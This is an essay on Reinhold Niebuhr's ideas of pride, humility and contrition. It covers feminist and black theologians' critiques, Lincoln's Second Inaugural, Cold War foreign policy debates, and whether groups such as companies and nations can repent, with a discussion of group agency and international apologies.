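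Humility also does not help decide who is right. If every party to a dispute has a limited and self-interested view, a judge still has to find out whose view is closer to the facts. Niebuhr came to put more weight on methods for doing this. *Prophet for a Secular Age*, an article in The New Leader, quotes his later commitment to the freedom to subject all dogmatic and historical statements to "rigorous inquiry". Humility might make someone willing to submit to such an inquiry, but he would still need the inquiry to find out where he was mistaken.

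### Niebuhr's own case

In 1952, the year *The Irony of American History* came out, Niebuhr had a stroke that lamed his left side. In *A View of Life from the Sidelines*, written in 1967 and published after his death, Niebuhr (1984) described what he had since learned about himself.

The essay recounts a comic episode from Niebuhr's depressions, when he was full of anxiety about the future. About twice a week someone wrote to ask him about the origin of the Serenity Prayer, in which he had asked God for the grace to accept what cannot be changed, and each reply embarrassed him. When he confessed this to his doctor, he was told that nobody expects doctors and preachers to practise what they preach, which Niebuhr called a "minimal consolation". The joke let him admit the gap between his teaching and his state of mind, but he remained anxious, much as the sermon would lead one to expect.

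Niebuhr also made a more serious discovery about his motives. For decades he had taught that self-regard is mixed into everything people do, but he had not rigorously applied this to himself. His wife, Ursula, had often protested when he was exhausted and about to leave for yet another conference, and he had always replied that the cause was important. It had never occurred to him, he wrote, that he might have been so diligent because "the invitations flattered my vanity".

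Niebuhr's case is good evidence that a person can understand a doctrine of pride, and even be famous for it, without recognising his own pride. It is also awkward for the view that the decisive judgment comes from God. Niebuhr believed in that judgment all along, yet it was his wife who objected to the trips at the time, and he overruled her. He saw her point only after illness gave him time to look back. By then he could no longer travel as he had, so he never had to prove he had changed by turning down an invitation.

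The essay, however, suggests how a person can judge his past self without excusing his present one. Niebuhr does not claim that the insight made him a saint, and he notes that invalids are known for their tyranny. He had become less combative, especially towards Catholics, but he could not tell whether this came from wisdom, from better knowledge of the good and evil in every cause, or from the irresponsibility of someone no longer in the fight. He hoped it came from experience. He reached these doubts about his present self by ordinary reflection, although a lifetime of prayer may have given him the habit.

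### Is pride everyone's chief fault?

Niebuhr says in the same essay that he relied casually on his wife's help with his writing until he fell ill, which he blames on his "male pride". She told him repeatedly that he would do as much for her if she were the invalid. He doubted it, because he believed in "the superior agape of woman". *Agape* is the New Testament's word for self-giving love.

He meant this as a confession and a compliment, but some feminist theologians would have objected to it. In *The Human Situation*, Valerie Saiving (1960) argued that theologians such as Niebuhr had mistaken men's typical temptations for everyone's. They identified sin with pride and self-assertion, so they prescribed self-giving love as the cure. Saiving thought that women in her society were more likely to fail by losing themselves in other people's needs until they had no purpose or judgment of their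 own. A woman in this position who hears that she must give up her claims may think her healthy wish to become someone is a sin.

Judith Plaskow developed the criticism at book length in *Sex, Sin and Grace* (1980), putting more emphasis on the social expectations that produce this self-abandonment. She argued that Niebuhr's theology reinforces these expectations by making self-sacrifice the highest form of love. Niebuhr had a second category of sin, sensuality, but he gave it much less attention than pride and did not use it to describe women who neglect their own development.

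If Saiving and Plaskow are right, the sequence in "Humour and Faith" suits only some people. Someone who thinks too little of herself does not need to discover that her pretensions are ridiculous. Contrition will make her problem worse if she repents of demanding too much when she has hardly demanded anything.

Niebuhr had the beginnings of an answer in the title sermon, where he says that people are tempted either to claim too central a place in the scheme of things or, at the opposite extreme, to flee their responsibilities by denying the freedom that sets them apart from other creatures. "Humour and Faith" likewise describes people who try to escape from their greatness into their weakness. By this standard, a woman who has never formed a judgment of her own may also be at fault, and contrition would require her to take up a responsibility instead of giving up a claim.

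The sermon also describes a kind of humour that could help her. Niebuhr observes that victims of tyranny have used wit to preserve their self-respect, by creating a private world in which the tyrant looks ridiculous. Laughter can evidently raise people's opinion of themselves as well as lower it. He never asks whether some form of contrition could also raise it.

Niebuhr's distinction leaves open the harder question of who is to blame. To say that someone is fleeing from responsibility implies that she could have accepted it. If her family and teachers have discouraged her from doing so since childhood, much of the fault is theirs, and calling on her to repent misplaces the blame. Niebuhr also gives no method for telling which temptation a person has given in to. A confident preacher who tells a congregation to be humbler will be right about some of them and harm others, and he is likely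 to judge them by his own case.

### Cone's charge

James Cone, a founder of black liberation theology, taught for decades at Niebuhr's former seminary. In *The Cross and the Lynching Tree*, Cone (2011) accused Niebuhr of a failure of moral imagination. Few American theologians had thought as deeply about the cross, yet Niebuhr did not connect the crucifixion with the white mobs who had tortured and hanged thousands of black Americans, many of them within his lifetime. Cone acknowledged that Niebuhr condemned racism. But after the Supreme Court ruled against school segregation in 1954, Niebuhr advised patience with white southerners and declined Martin Luther King Jr.'s request to sign a petition for the protection of black schoolchildren.

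The 1946 sermons support both parts of this judgment. Niebuhr writes that race prejudice leads to "the most terrible cruelties" and grows from the same mixture of ignorance and anxiety as the remarks heard at nearly every dinner party. This was an acute observation to share with white college students. In "Humour and Faith" he discusses the crowd that jeered at Christ on the cross, and a few pages later he admires enslaved people's wisdom in using laughter to make their lives more bearable. He does not mention the American crowds who had gathered, sometimes in a festive mood, to watch lynchings.

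Niebuhr's own alternative to pride, the refusal of responsibility, better describes what went wrong here. He had an audience and knew what race pride could do, but he did much less about it than about Hitler or Stalin. His defenders could call this prudence, since he reasonably feared that rapid change would provoke white resistance and set back the cause. But the people who would suffer from the delay were not the people recommending it. Niebuhr had written well about how interest distorts judgment, and he had reason to wonder whether patience seemed wise to him partly because he had little to lose by waiting.

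So Niebuhr's distinction can describe the fault once someone has pointed it out, but it did not enable him to see it. In the 1967 essay he names the civil rights movement as one of the two great moral issues of the day and takes comfort in how well Christians and Jews were working together on it. He confesses to vanity about his travels and to taking his wife for granted, but confesses nothing about race. His wife or his illness had made him aware of the faults he did acknowledge, and the sermon's emphasis on God as judge may have made it easier to miss the others. Paul could call it "a small thing to be judged of men", but a man who takes that attitude towards all human judgment may never hear from the people he has failed.

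## Can a person or a nation be contrite and still use power?

People who become contrite in private life can often stop what they were doing, as the Pharisee could. A president who recognises his nation's pretensions in the middle of a war still has to decide whether to fight on, and Niebuhr thought he could keep both his contrition and his cause. His example was Abraham Lincoln, whose Second Inaugural Address Niebuhr considered "almost a perfect model" of how to combine the two.

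### Lincoln's two attitudes

Lincoln gave his Second Inaugural Address in March 1865, after almost four years of civil war, when the Union was about to win. He left no doubt that slavery was wrong. He found it strange that anyone would dare to ask for God's help in "wringing their bread from the sweat of other men's faces", but immediately added "let us judge not, that we be not judged". He said that "The Almighty has His own purposes", and that both sides prayed to the same God, who had not fully answered the prayers of either.

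Lincoln could be certain that slavery was wrong and still doubt that God wanted everything the Union wanted, because the first judgment concerns a practice and the second concerns one side's aims. David Bromwich, reviewing a reprint of Niebuhr's book in the London Review of Books, takes Lincoln to mean that if God was at work in the war, he was punishing both sides, the North for conniving at slavery and the South for extending it. On this reading, the North's confession depends on the condemnation of slavery, since northerners would have had nothing to repent of in tolerating a harmless practice.

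Lincoln wanted to finish the war, and his humility did not lead him to offer the South a truce on its own terms. He meant to act on the right "as God gives us to see the right", while admitting that he might not see it perfectly. His humility affected what he claimed for his side and how he proposed to treat the enemy, "with malice toward none; with charity for all". A government that believed it was carrying out God's sentence on the South would have had less reason to be lenient.

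Niebuhr admitted one of the model's limits. The United States and the Soviet Union lacked the common ground that North and South had in a shared Bible. He still thought it dangerous to describe the Cold War as a struggle between a God-fearing civilisation and a godless one. In his view, communists were dangerous because they did have a god, the supposed logic of history, which they used to justify whatever they wanted. He thought Christians were always tempted to use their own God in the same way.

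Lincoln also spoke when victory was near and generosity was relatively easy. The "both sides" of his speech are North and South, which leaves out the enslaved, who were also a party to the conflict and bore no guilt for slavery. Charity towards defeated slaveholders could easily harm the people they had enslaved, as patience with white southerners harmed Black Americans in Niebuhr's own time. Niebuhr does not consider this when he recommends Lincoln's example.

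### Two ways of claiming innocence

Niebuhr thought American idealists in 1952 were making one of two opposite mistakes. Some wanted the country to give up the responsibilities of power to keep its soul pure. Others insisted that anything it did in a good cause must be "unequivocally virtuous". The first group would renounce the atomic bomb whatever the consequences, and the second would deny that it was anything to feel guilty about.

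Both groups assume that only an innocent nation may use power. One concludes that a guilty nation must not use it, and the other that a nation which has to use it must be innocent. Niebuhr (2022) rejects this assumption in *Our Chances for Peace*, a 1947 essay republished by the magazine Providence. He concedes that Americans might not be good enough to defend other free peoples, but adds that "men and nations are never good enough for the responsibilities they face". If people had to be innocent to act, nobody could oppose a tyrant.

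The same essay describes a mistake that conscientious people are especially likely to make. Niebuhr recalled that before the war some honest Christians felt that Hitler could not be as bad as he seemed, because they themselves were not as good as they pretended. They were right about themselves, but their own faults were not evidence about Hitler. Niebuhr concluded that people need more than religious self-criticism to make political decisions. They also have to find out what the other side is doing.

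Niebuhr saw communism as a warning against the opposite mistake, treating dubious means as harmless because the end is good. He thought Americans could make it too. He wrote that they must continue to take "morally hazardous actions" to preserve their civilisation, but must not become complacent about how much self-interest and passion entered into them.

### Why not simply follow the national interest?

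George Kennan, the diplomat who designed the American policy of containing Soviet power, had a simpler remedy for national vanity. In *American Diplomacy, 1900–1950* he complained that Americans trusted too much in legal and moral schemes, gave too little thought to how their policies affected other countries, and assumed that other peoples were like themselves. He advised them to go back to pursuing the national interest, because he thought a nation can know what is good for itself but should be less sure that it knows what is good for others.

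Niebuhr agreed with most of the diagnosis and thought the advice was modest as far as it went. But he wrote that "egotism is not the proper cure for an abstract and pretentious idealism". A country as strong as the United States affects other peoples whether or not it thinks about them. If it attends only to its own interests, it will harm them through indifference, and choosing this policy out of humility won't lessen the harm.

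Kennan could reply that Americans had got into trouble precisely by concerning themselves with the good of people they did not understand. Niebuhr's answer was to let those people speak. He quoted the Declaration of Independence on "a decent respect for the opinions of mankind" and gave the rearmament of West Germany as an example. On his account, the Americans had pressed for it too hastily and overlooked dangers obvious to Europeans, while the Europeans had fears that might have kept West Germany out of the Western alliance altogether. The compromise was better than what either side had wanted, and nobody had needed to know the right answer in advance.

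Bromwich thinks the disagreement may be a difference of shading with no practical consequence, and that Kennan's willingness to wait for Soviet communism to burn itself out has worn surprisingly well. This is fair about the Soviet Union, since Niebuhr mostly supported containment too. The difference matters more for weak countries. A government that follows Kennan's rule will listen to West Germany or France because it needs them, but it has no comparable reason to listen to a poor country whose objections it can safely ignore. Niebuhr gives it one, because he thinks the rights of other communities limit a nation's ambitions even when the nation doesn't need those communities.

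### Confession as an excuse

Noam Chomsky, the linguist and critic of American foreign policy, thought Niebuhr owed his success to the comfort his teachings offered. Niebuhr taught that sin taints every historical achievement and that people must sometimes choose evil for the sake of good. Chomsky called these "soothing doctrines" for those about to "set forth on a life of crime". He connected them with a secret 1948 document in which Kennan urged Americans to drop "idealistic slogans" and think in terms of power. The blog post *Heavy rests the crown* reprints Chomsky's criticism from an article by Jeet Heer.

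Chomsky is unfair to treat Niebuhr and Kennan as allies on this point, since Niebuhr explicitly rejected national interest as the standard for policy. But the charge does not depend on Kennan. An official considering the coup that the CIA promoted in Iran in 1953 could have learned from Niebuhr that he would be guilty of something whether he helped overthrow the Iranian government or did nothing and Iran fell under Soviet influence. If every option carries guilt, guilt gives him no reason to prefer one to another, and he can choose on other grounds. He may even feel braver than his critics, because he is willing to dirty his hands and they are not.

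Niebuhr's biographer, Fox (1984), gives some support to the charge in *Reinhold Niebuhr's Revolution*. He writes that Niebuhr's theology "gave moral sanction" to the policies of the liberals who came to power in the 1960s, and that Niebuhr's name and image helped to support their interventions abroad. McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's national security adviser, said in 1963 that Niebuhr was probably the most influential single mind behind the American combination of moral purpose and political realism.

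Fox also thinks these admirers simplified Niebuhr. They spoke of the "necessary amorality" of foreign affairs, whereas he had stressed their "ambiguous morality". The official planning the coup would have nothing to confess if foreign policy were amoral, but moral standards still apply when its morality is ambiguous, so he has to explain why he is falling short of them.

Niebuhr could also say that this official is not contrite, because someone who confesses and then does exactly what he had already planned has given up no pretension. This is right, but officials can still borrow the language of contrition. Psychological experiments on moral licensing can help show whether confession makes people freer to misbehave. Moral licensing is the hypothesis that having done or said something good has this effect.

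### Equal sin and unequal guilt

Niebuhr had a better answer in *The Nature and Destiny of Man*, where he argued that people are equal in sin but unequal in guilt. He used "sin" for the self-centredness everyone shares and "guilt" for the actual injustice it produces, for which some people are much more responsible than others.

Niebuhr relies on the same distinction in *The Irony of American History*. The rich and powerful are usually less humble than the poor, which puts them at a disadvantage before God, but it does not follow that they are "morally inferior to the poor in every court of judgment". He also says that other people's vanities are "not different in kind, though possibly in degree" from our own. Lincoln's speech, as Bromwich reads it, makes a similar distinction, treating both North and South as sinners but the extension of slavery as worse than its toleration.

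The distinction between sin and guilt defeats the argument that excused the official. All his options involve sin, so that fact cannot help him choose, but some involve more guilt than others. He cannot defend the coup by saying that everyone sins, because he has to show that it would do less wrong than the alternatives.

*Original Sin, Natural Law, and Politics* (1956), an essay in Partisan Review, quotes Niebuhr's admission that Christians hold a "seemingly absurd position", that people sin inevitably and are still responsible for it. Even if an official was bound to do some wrong during his career, he was not bound to promote a particular coup, so he is answerable for choosing to do so and cannot excuse it as inevitable.

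Niebuhr does not, however, explain how to measure guilt. He does not say how much injustice a government may do to prevent a greater one, or how certain it must be that the greater one is coming. The official has to work this out by ordinary moral and political reasoning, and he will probably count the harms done to his own country more carefully than the harms it does. Niebuhr himself may have left out much of his own country's guilt when he compared it with that of others. The New Republic's *God's Realist* reports that the historian Christopher Lasch complained in 1965 that Niebuhr was quick to see the Soviet Union as a scourge but virtually blind to American exploitation of poorer countries.

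### Does this forbid anything in particular?

Niebuhr did condemn some particular acts. In 1946, as Bromwich recounts, he helped draft and signed a statement by the Federal Council of Churches that called the surprise bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki "morally indefensible". The signatories accepted that the bombings might well have shortened the war, but thought the moral harm too great. They did not excuse their own side by pointing to what Japan had done.

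By 1952 Niebuhr was defending the threat to use the same kind of weapon. This may be consistent, since a threat that prevents a war does less harm than the destruction of a city. But the distinction between sin and guilt does not settle how great a danger would justify carrying out the threat.

Niebuhr also opposed preventive war, in which a nation attacks because it expects to have to fight later, mainly because he thought it rested on pretension. The Cold War demanded great efforts without any promise of success, and he feared that Americans would lose patience and try to end their frustrations in "one final and mighty effort". To justify this, they would have to claim to know that the enemy would never change and that war was coming anyway, and Niebuhr thought nobody could know that.

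Niebuhr's position also counts against secret coups, although he does not draw this conclusion. He wanted powerful nations to submit their policies to the scrutiny of other countries, because otherwise they are "judges in their own case". The CIA kept its part in the Iranian coup secret, so other countries had no chance to object beforehand. An official who took Niebuhr seriously would have needed a very strong reason to exempt the coup from outside judgment, and his own confidence that it was necessary would not have been enough.

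Niebuhr's view rules out some things, but mostly through what he says about limited knowledge and outside scrutiny. His idea that people are equally sinful but unequally guilty rules out a bad excuse, but people who reject that excuse can still disagree about what to do. In 1965 Vice President Hubert Humphrey, an old friend, invoked Niebuhr's stand against the Nazis in support of the Vietnam War. Niebuhr deplored this and came to regard the war as a catastrophe. Both men knew that their country was sinful, but they disagreed about what it was doing in Vietnam. *A Tempered Liberalism* (2016) argues that Niebuhr's contribution to political ethics lies partly in an ethos, a set of dispositions such as humility, moderation and scepticism. These dispositions may make a person less likely to do certain things, but they don't prohibit specific acts.

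### Hauerwas and the refusal of violence

In *With the Grain of the Universe*, Stanley Hauerwas, an American theologian and pacifist, accused Niebuhr of talking mainly about human beings when he claimed to be talking about God. Niebuhr began with what history seems to show about human nature and asked what Christians could responsibly do in such a world. Hauerwas thinks they should begin with Jesus and live as he taught, even when this seems politically useless. According to the magazine *America*, Niebuhr's reading of history led him to accept that war is sometimes necessary, while Hauerwas hears in Jesus a command to turn the other cheek.

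Hauerwas's pacifist need not be making the first of the errors that Niebuhr rejected, giving up power in order to stay pure. He can refuse to kill because he is obeying Jesus, without supposing that the refusal makes him innocent. He may be as conscious of sin as Niebuhr's statesman, but he denies that sinfulness gives him permission to do what Jesus forbade.

Niebuhr's stronger reply, in *The Irony of American History*, is that individuals can sacrifice their lives for an end they may never see achieved, but nations cannot sacrifice themselves in the same way. Unlike a man who turns his own cheek, a president who declines to resist an invader exposes millions of people who may not have agreed to suffer. Niebuhr also thought non-violence could do harm. He admired Gandhi, but pointed out that Gandhi's boycott of British cotton left children in Manchester undernourished.

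Hauerwas could accept all this and conclude that Christians should not expect to govern as other people do. He and Niebuhr therefore disagree about whether responsibility for a nation can override what Jesus commands an individual. Niebuhr's account of contrition doesn't settle that question, because a Christian could be contrite while holding either view.

### Restraint or responsible action?

Readers who accept that nations may use force still disagree about how much force Niebuhr would support. Andrew Bacevich, a historian and retired army officer, presents him as a critic of American ambition. The title of Bacevich's lecture *Illusions of Managing History* (2008) echoes Niebuhr's remark about American "dreams of managing history". In his introduction to the reprint of *The Irony of American History*, Bacevich used the book to criticize President George W. Bush and the Iraq war, and called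 it the most important book ever written on American foreign policy.

Christopher Chivvis draws a similar but milder lesson in the Carnegie Endowment's *The Humility of Restraint* (2021). He reads Niebuhr as making a classic argument for humility, and thinks Niebuhr's warnings about anti-communist excess apply to American rivalry with China. But he notes that Niebuhr did not reject military power, though he preferred diplomacy and economic aid.

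Sitman (2012) sharply criticized Bacevich's introduction in *How to Read Reinhold Niebuhr, After 9–11*, published in the journal Society. Sitman complained that Bacevich had attended to Niebuhr's criticism of those who think their cause makes them virtuous but neglected his criticism of those who renounce power to stay pure. Bacevich had also written that Osama bin Laden's illusions had a parallel in Bush's, since both wanted to change the Middle East radically. Sitman thought that this comparison erased real moral differences. It would if Bacevich meant that the two men were equally guilty, but if he meant only that both overestimated their power over history, Niebuhr had said much the same about liberals and communists.

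Sitman's other main objection is that the invasion of Iraq was not equivalent to the preventive war Niebuhr was writing about, a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. He is right that the scale of the destruction helps explain why Niebuhr was so firm. But Niebuhr's worry about impatience and false certainty also applies to conventional wars. If American leaders invaded Iraq because they were tired of containing a threat and too sure of what would follow, they made the kind of mistake Niebuhr described, though with less at stake.

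Sitman does not conclude that Niebuhr would have supported the war. He also criticises its supporters for using Niebuhr's sense of tragedy to justify force while underestimating how the use of power distorts a nation's view of itself. He thinks it least helpful to search Niebuhr's books for opinions on events after Niebuhr's death. The dispute is therefore narrower than it first appears, because Chivvis and Sitman could both accept that Niebuhr wanted Americans to use their power and to distrust their reasons for using it.

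A government can easily claim to be contrite while still using power. In a 2006 essay that Bromwich discusses, Peter Beinart argued that Americans who know that power can corrupt them will seek "the constraints that empires refuse", and that this makes national greatness possible. Bromwich objected that Niebuhr very rarely spoke of national greatness and allowed no nation to be a moral exception. Beinart's claim can at least be tested by looking at whether a country accepts constraints. Bromwich points out that the United States had declined to recognise the authority of the International Criminal Court even before Bush took office.

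## Can a nation or a company repent?

Lincoln could be contrite about the war while most of the Union was not. When a government or a company apologizes, it is not obvious who is repenting. Niebuhr thought groups were much worse at repenting than the people in them.

### Why groups resist self-criticism

In a chapter on the morality of nations in *Moral Man and Immoral Society* (1932), Niebuhr argued that a nation finds it especially hard to criticise itself, because force and emotion hold it together more than thought does, and because most of its citizens never meet the foreigners its policies affect.

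Critics do appear inside a nation, but most of its members, especially those who govern, see criticism as disunity. They cannot easily tell it from conflict that would break the nation up, so they treat the reformer much as they treat the criminal. Niebuhr returned to this in *The Irony of American History*, where Pontius Pilate, the Roman governor who had Christ crucified, represents the "moral mediocrity of all communities". Christ and the criminal both violated the minimal order Pilate upheld, which Niebuhr calls "too low for the Saviour and too high for the criminal", and Pilate could not tell them apart.

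The 1932 chapter also explains how unselfish people can make up a selfish nation. A soldier who dies for his country gives up everything, but his government may have sent him to fight for a trade route. His sacrifice makes the cause look noble to people at home, which makes the selfishness harder to see. Something similar can happen in a company whose staff have worked late for years out of loyalty. When a customer complains that the product hurt him, they may take the complaint as an insult to their devotion.

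In *The Conflict between Nations and Nations and between Nations and God*, an essay written soon after the Second World War, Niebuhr (2021) wondered whether nations could ever have anything but a "semi-pagan arrogance", even when they called themselves Christian. He looked to individual believers to soften it with some pity and mercy. He thought nations were bad at self-criticism, but he did not excuse them for it. According to Bromwich, in *The Self-Deceptions of Empire*, Niebuhr urges readers in his political writings to hold nations as closely as possible to the standard they apply to individuals.

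Groups also have an advantage that Niebuhr overlooked, because one person can judge what another did. He argued in "Humour and Faith" that a man cannot properly judge himself, since the self who judges today may have the same fault as the self who acted yesterday. But a nation can have an opposition party, and a company can hire an auditor who had no part in the decision. These critics may share the group's vanities, but they do not have to defend their own conduct.

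### Three ways to discipline power

Since Niebuhr did not expect nations to restrain themselves unaided, he considered how democracies had restrained power at home. He lists three methods in chapter 7 of *The Irony of American History*:

- They distribute economic and political power, so that nobody has too much of it.
- They bring power under social and political review, so that those who hold it have to answer for what they do.
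- They try to establish religious and moral checks within the people who hold it.

Niebuhr thought the first method was "not relevant" between nations because, for generations, no world government would have the authority to take power from the United States and give it to others. He expected American predominance to last for decades and to end when new forces or coalitions arose, not through a constitution.

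He thought the second was already possible. The United Nations could do little to reconcile the communist and non-communist worlds, but it made the most powerful democracies expose their policies to world opinion. He hoped Europe would unite enough to speak with one voice, and Asian countries would gain enough influence to correct Western bias. Otherwise a strong nation acquires a "bogus omniscience", because the weak do not dare contradict it. He quoted a European statesman who feared that American power, combined with American idealism, would leave Europeans "too impotent to correct you when you are wrong" and Americans too idealistic to correct themselves.

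Review by other countries can also strengthen critics at home. Niebuhr expected many Americans to oppose a preventive war, and he thought they would be more likely to succeed if a community of nations made the decision.

The third method was also possible, but only through a nation's culture and individual citizens. Most people take this method to mean cultivating a sense of justice. Niebuhr thought humility might matter more, because "a too confident sense of justice always leads to injustice".

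The statesman's remark exposes a weakness in this scheme. Review corrects a powerful nation only if the nation has reason to care what the reviewers think, so the second method depends partly on the first. Companies are easier to correct, since governments can break up monopolies and courts can compel companies to open their files. But a very large company in a small country may face its reviewers much as the United States faced Europe in 1951.

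### Can a group be sorry when its members are not?

Imagine a drug company that is proud of how carefully it tests its products. Doctors report that one of its drugs is injuring patients, but the company's scientists dismiss the reports because they trust their own trials more than stories from outsiders. The drug stays on sale for two more years. This is an irony in Niebuhr's sense, since the company's real virtue made it careless about evidence from anyone else. By the time the facts come out, the scientists have retired, and it is unclear whether anyone is left to repent.

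List and Pettit (2011), in *Group Agency*, argue that group agents really exist over and above the individuals who compose them, and that this is not mysterious. Members can authorise a group to act for them, knowingly pursue its ends, or both. Through its procedures, the group then forms its own judgements, which can differ from what most members think.

Suppose the company's three directors have to decide whether it was at fault. They agree that it was at fault if the drug caused the injuries and the company could have known this in time.

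| | The drug caused the injuries | The company could have known | The company was at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| First director | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second director | Yes | No | No |
| Third director | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. The problem extends beyond majority voting. *Group Agency* considers four conditions for any method of combining opinions. The method should work whatever consistent opinions each member holds, give the group consistent and complete judgements, count all members equally, and settle each question only by what members think about that question, using the same rule for every question. No method can meet all four when the questions are linked as these are.

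The board could vote only on the two factual questions and accept the conclusion that follows, in which case the company judges itself at fault although two of its three directors disagree. Or it could vote only on fault, in which case the company clears itself. So a company's ability to admit a wrong may depend on its voting rule, and directors who fear a lawsuit have a motive to choose the rule that acquits them.

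This makes Niebuhr's complaint about "inchoate organs of self-criticism" more precise. A group needs a procedure that can reach an unwelcome conclusion about the group itself, and the power to act on that conclusion. The drug company may well have both, since its board can weigh evidence and withdraw a drug. The company may also be the only agent to blame for the whole delay, if each scientist saw only a few of the reports.

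The philosopher Margaret Gilbert begins with smaller cases, such as that of Jack and Jim, who agree to set a fire in a dry valley in California. In *Foundations and Consequences of Collective Moral Responsibility*, Gilbert (2011) says that they make a joint commitment, which means that each openly shows he is ready for the two of them to pursue a goal "as a body". Neither can cancel the commitment alone, and each has the standing to rebuke the other for not doing his part. Members of a large population can make such commitments without meeting, and can authorise a leader to make further ones on their behalf.

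In Gilbert's view, a group's guilt does not settle whether any particular member is guilty. One member may have agreed to take part only because another would otherwise have attacked him. A citizen may have voted against the leader who started a war and protested against the war itself. Gilbert thinks such a citizen can still reasonably feel bad about what "we" did. She calls this membership guilt, and says it implies no personal fault.

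A group's remorse does not consist of its members' feelings. Gilbert's essay *Collective remorse* compares three accounts. On the first, members feel remorse for their own contributions. On the second, they feel it for what the group did. On the third, they jointly commit themselves to act, as far as they can, like a single remorseful body. No member has to feel anything, but each has to help by what he says and does, and in a large group an authorised representative would normally make the apology. The abstract suggests that this third kind of remorse, when one nation has it towards another, is especially likely to contribute to peace.

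The theory that a group's guilt rests on its members' joint commitment can make that guilt sound like an agreed performance. Wilkins (2002), in *Joint Commitments*, questions whether a collective judgement that nobody need feel can adequately account for guilt feelings, and whether the theory helps to resolve social conflicts. Gilbert (2002), in *Collective Guilt and Collective Guilt Feelings*, suggests that members may feel pangs of guilt because of the joint commitment, and that these might count as the felt side of the group's guilt. León and Zahavi, in *How we feel*, object, partly on the basis of research on child development, that people can share emotions without any joint commitment.

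There is a similar dispute about corporate apologies. The philosopher Cohen argues that companies can apologise for their wrongs and often should. Wringe (2024) finds his case convincing, but takes seriously the objection that an apology by its nature requires emotion.

For Niebuhr's problem, the commitment matters more than the emotion. If the drug company's directors weep in public but keep ignoring outside doctors, their pretension is intact and more patients will suffer. Binding the company to investigate every report from those doctors would give up at least the part of the pretension that did the damage, even if the directors felt nothing. Feelings still matter because directors who regret nothing will probably look for ways around the rule.

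Gilbert's account also suggests how to distinguish repentance from public relations. If a director and his colleagues have jointly committed to repenting, he violates that commitment when he goes back to boasting about the company's trials, and they may rebuke him for it. They would not have this ground for rebuke if the apology had been only a press release.

### A working account of group contrition

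Nobody can look into a company's heart, so an account of its contrition has to refer to things that outsiders can check. Four seem necessary:

1. The group acknowledges the act. The drug company says that it kept the drug on sale after doctors had reported injuries, and does not merely regret that patients suffered.
2. It names the pretension. The company says that it trusted its own trials so completely that it stopped listening to anyone else.
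3. It limits its future conduct. It might give an independent panel the power to suspend sales when doctors report harm.
4. It repairs the harm as far as it can, for instance by paying for treatment.

A company can acknowledge the act and pay its victims while remaining as pleased with itself as before, as often happens in legal settlements. Naming its pretension turns the correction into contrition in Niebuhr's sense, but a company can easily fake this by confessing to a flattering fault, such as caring too much about innovation. Niebuhr's test for irony helps detect such a confession, because it requires the named fault to have helped cause the injuries.

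The company then shows whether its repentance is sincere by accepting or refusing a limit on its future conduct. Directors who no longer believe their trials are infallible have much less reason to refuse an outside check. They might object, perhaps rightly, that a particular panel is slow or incompetent, but they would then owe the patients some other limit that works.

This account leaves out the "broken spirit" that Niebuhr, quoting the Psalms, considered the source of real charity. It describes the most one can reasonably ask of an institution, but a believer may think that too little to call repentance.

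### Apologies between nations

In *Sorry States* (2008), Lind compared South Korea's relations with Japan and France's relations with Germany after the Second World War. She found that denying past atrocities does harm, but that countries can reconcile with very little contrition. She was testing the view, held by many scholars and activists, that West Germany's memorials, textbooks and apologies reconciled it with its neighbours and that Japan should follow its example.

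Lind summarises her evidence in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Memory, Apologies, and International Reconciliation* (2008). South Koreans were cautiously hopeful whenever a Japanese prime minister apologised, but prominent Japanese politicians would then justify or deny the atrocities, and South Koreans would conclude the apology was insincere. In 2001 their president, Kim Dae-jung, asked how his people could make good friends with those who tried to forget the pain they had inflicted.

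France and West Germany do not fit the popular story, because French leaders and the French public already saw the West Germans as their closest friends by the early 1960s, before the most remarkable expressions of German atonement. West Germany had by then paid reparations to Israel and offered it a lukewarm apology, but its schools and commemorations dwelt mainly on what Germans had suffered. Britain and the United States became friendly with West Germany without apologising for firebombing its cities.

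Lind's most awkward finding for Niebuhr is that apologies can provoke a backlash at home. Conservatives often regard official contrition as unpatriotic and respond by celebrating the past, which alarms the foreigners the apology was meant to reassure. She reports such reactions in Austria, Britain, France, Switzerland, Italy and Belgium. In the United States, Congress, veterans' groups and the media protested against a planned Smithsonian exhibition that questioned whether the bombing of Hiroshima had been necessary. West Germany escaped the worst of this because its conservatives had an unusual incentive. They wanted reunification and protection from the Soviet Union, and for both they had to reassure NATO by clearly denouncing the Nazi past.

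Niebuhr wrote that a nation faces a choice between contrition and fury, as if it would respond as a single person. Lind's evidence suggests that a nation can show both at once, and that some citizens' contrition may provoke others' fury. In Gilbert's terms, a prime minister who apologises may not have the authority to commit the country to remorse, and the politicians who contradict him may not think they have broken any commitment. Lind calls it a "great irony" that attempts to soothe relations can inflame them. This would be ironic by Niebuhr's definition if the person apologising had claimed to speak for a nation that did not yet agree with him.

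Lind recommends remembrance that doesn't single out one country for blame. At Reims in 1962 and Verdun in 1984, French and German leaders commemorated what militarism and European anarchy had done to both peoples. An international inquiry into violence against women in wartime could likewise cover the women whom Japan's forces abused in the Second World War alongside victims of other armies. Niebuhr might have liked this tone, since he wanted Americans to feel contrite about frailties they shared with their enemies. But he also insisted that equally sinful people are not equally guilty, and a ceremony that laments militarism in general leaves out who invaded whom. Lind concedes that her approach is wrong if the goal is justice.

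Lind's findings do not show that contrition is useless. She measures whether former enemies come to trust each other, not whether the wrongdoer has given up its pretensions, and former enemies might trust each other because they fear a third country. She also studies only two pairs of countries, too few to settle when a backlash will occur, and says more research is needed. *Roundtable Discussion of Jennifer Lind's Sorry States* (Glaser, Berger and colleagues, 2009) summarises her advice that countries should acknowledge atrocities but be wary of frequent public apologies.

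Limits on conduct may have contributed a good deal to the early reconciliation between France and West Germany. By the mid-1950s West Germany had joined NATO and put its coal and steel industries under a common European authority. Its neighbours could see that it was less able to attack them, whatever was in its schoolbooks. If this is right, limits on conduct, the third part of the account, can reassure former victims before the second part has happened, though they do not give victims the truth.

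### Does the remedy need faith?

Niebuhr would have expected this kind of contrition to fail without religion. At the end of chapter 7, he says that the vanity in all human achievements is visible only from a height that people reach "only by faith". He argues that a nation's critics usually judge it by its own ideals. They say that America has not been free or democratic enough, so they never ask whether its devotion to freedom is part of the problem. Niebuhr writes that anything that fits rationally with a culture's ideals will in the end justify that culture's most cherished values. Only a God before whom the nations are "as a drop in the bucket" provides a standard that no nation made for itself.

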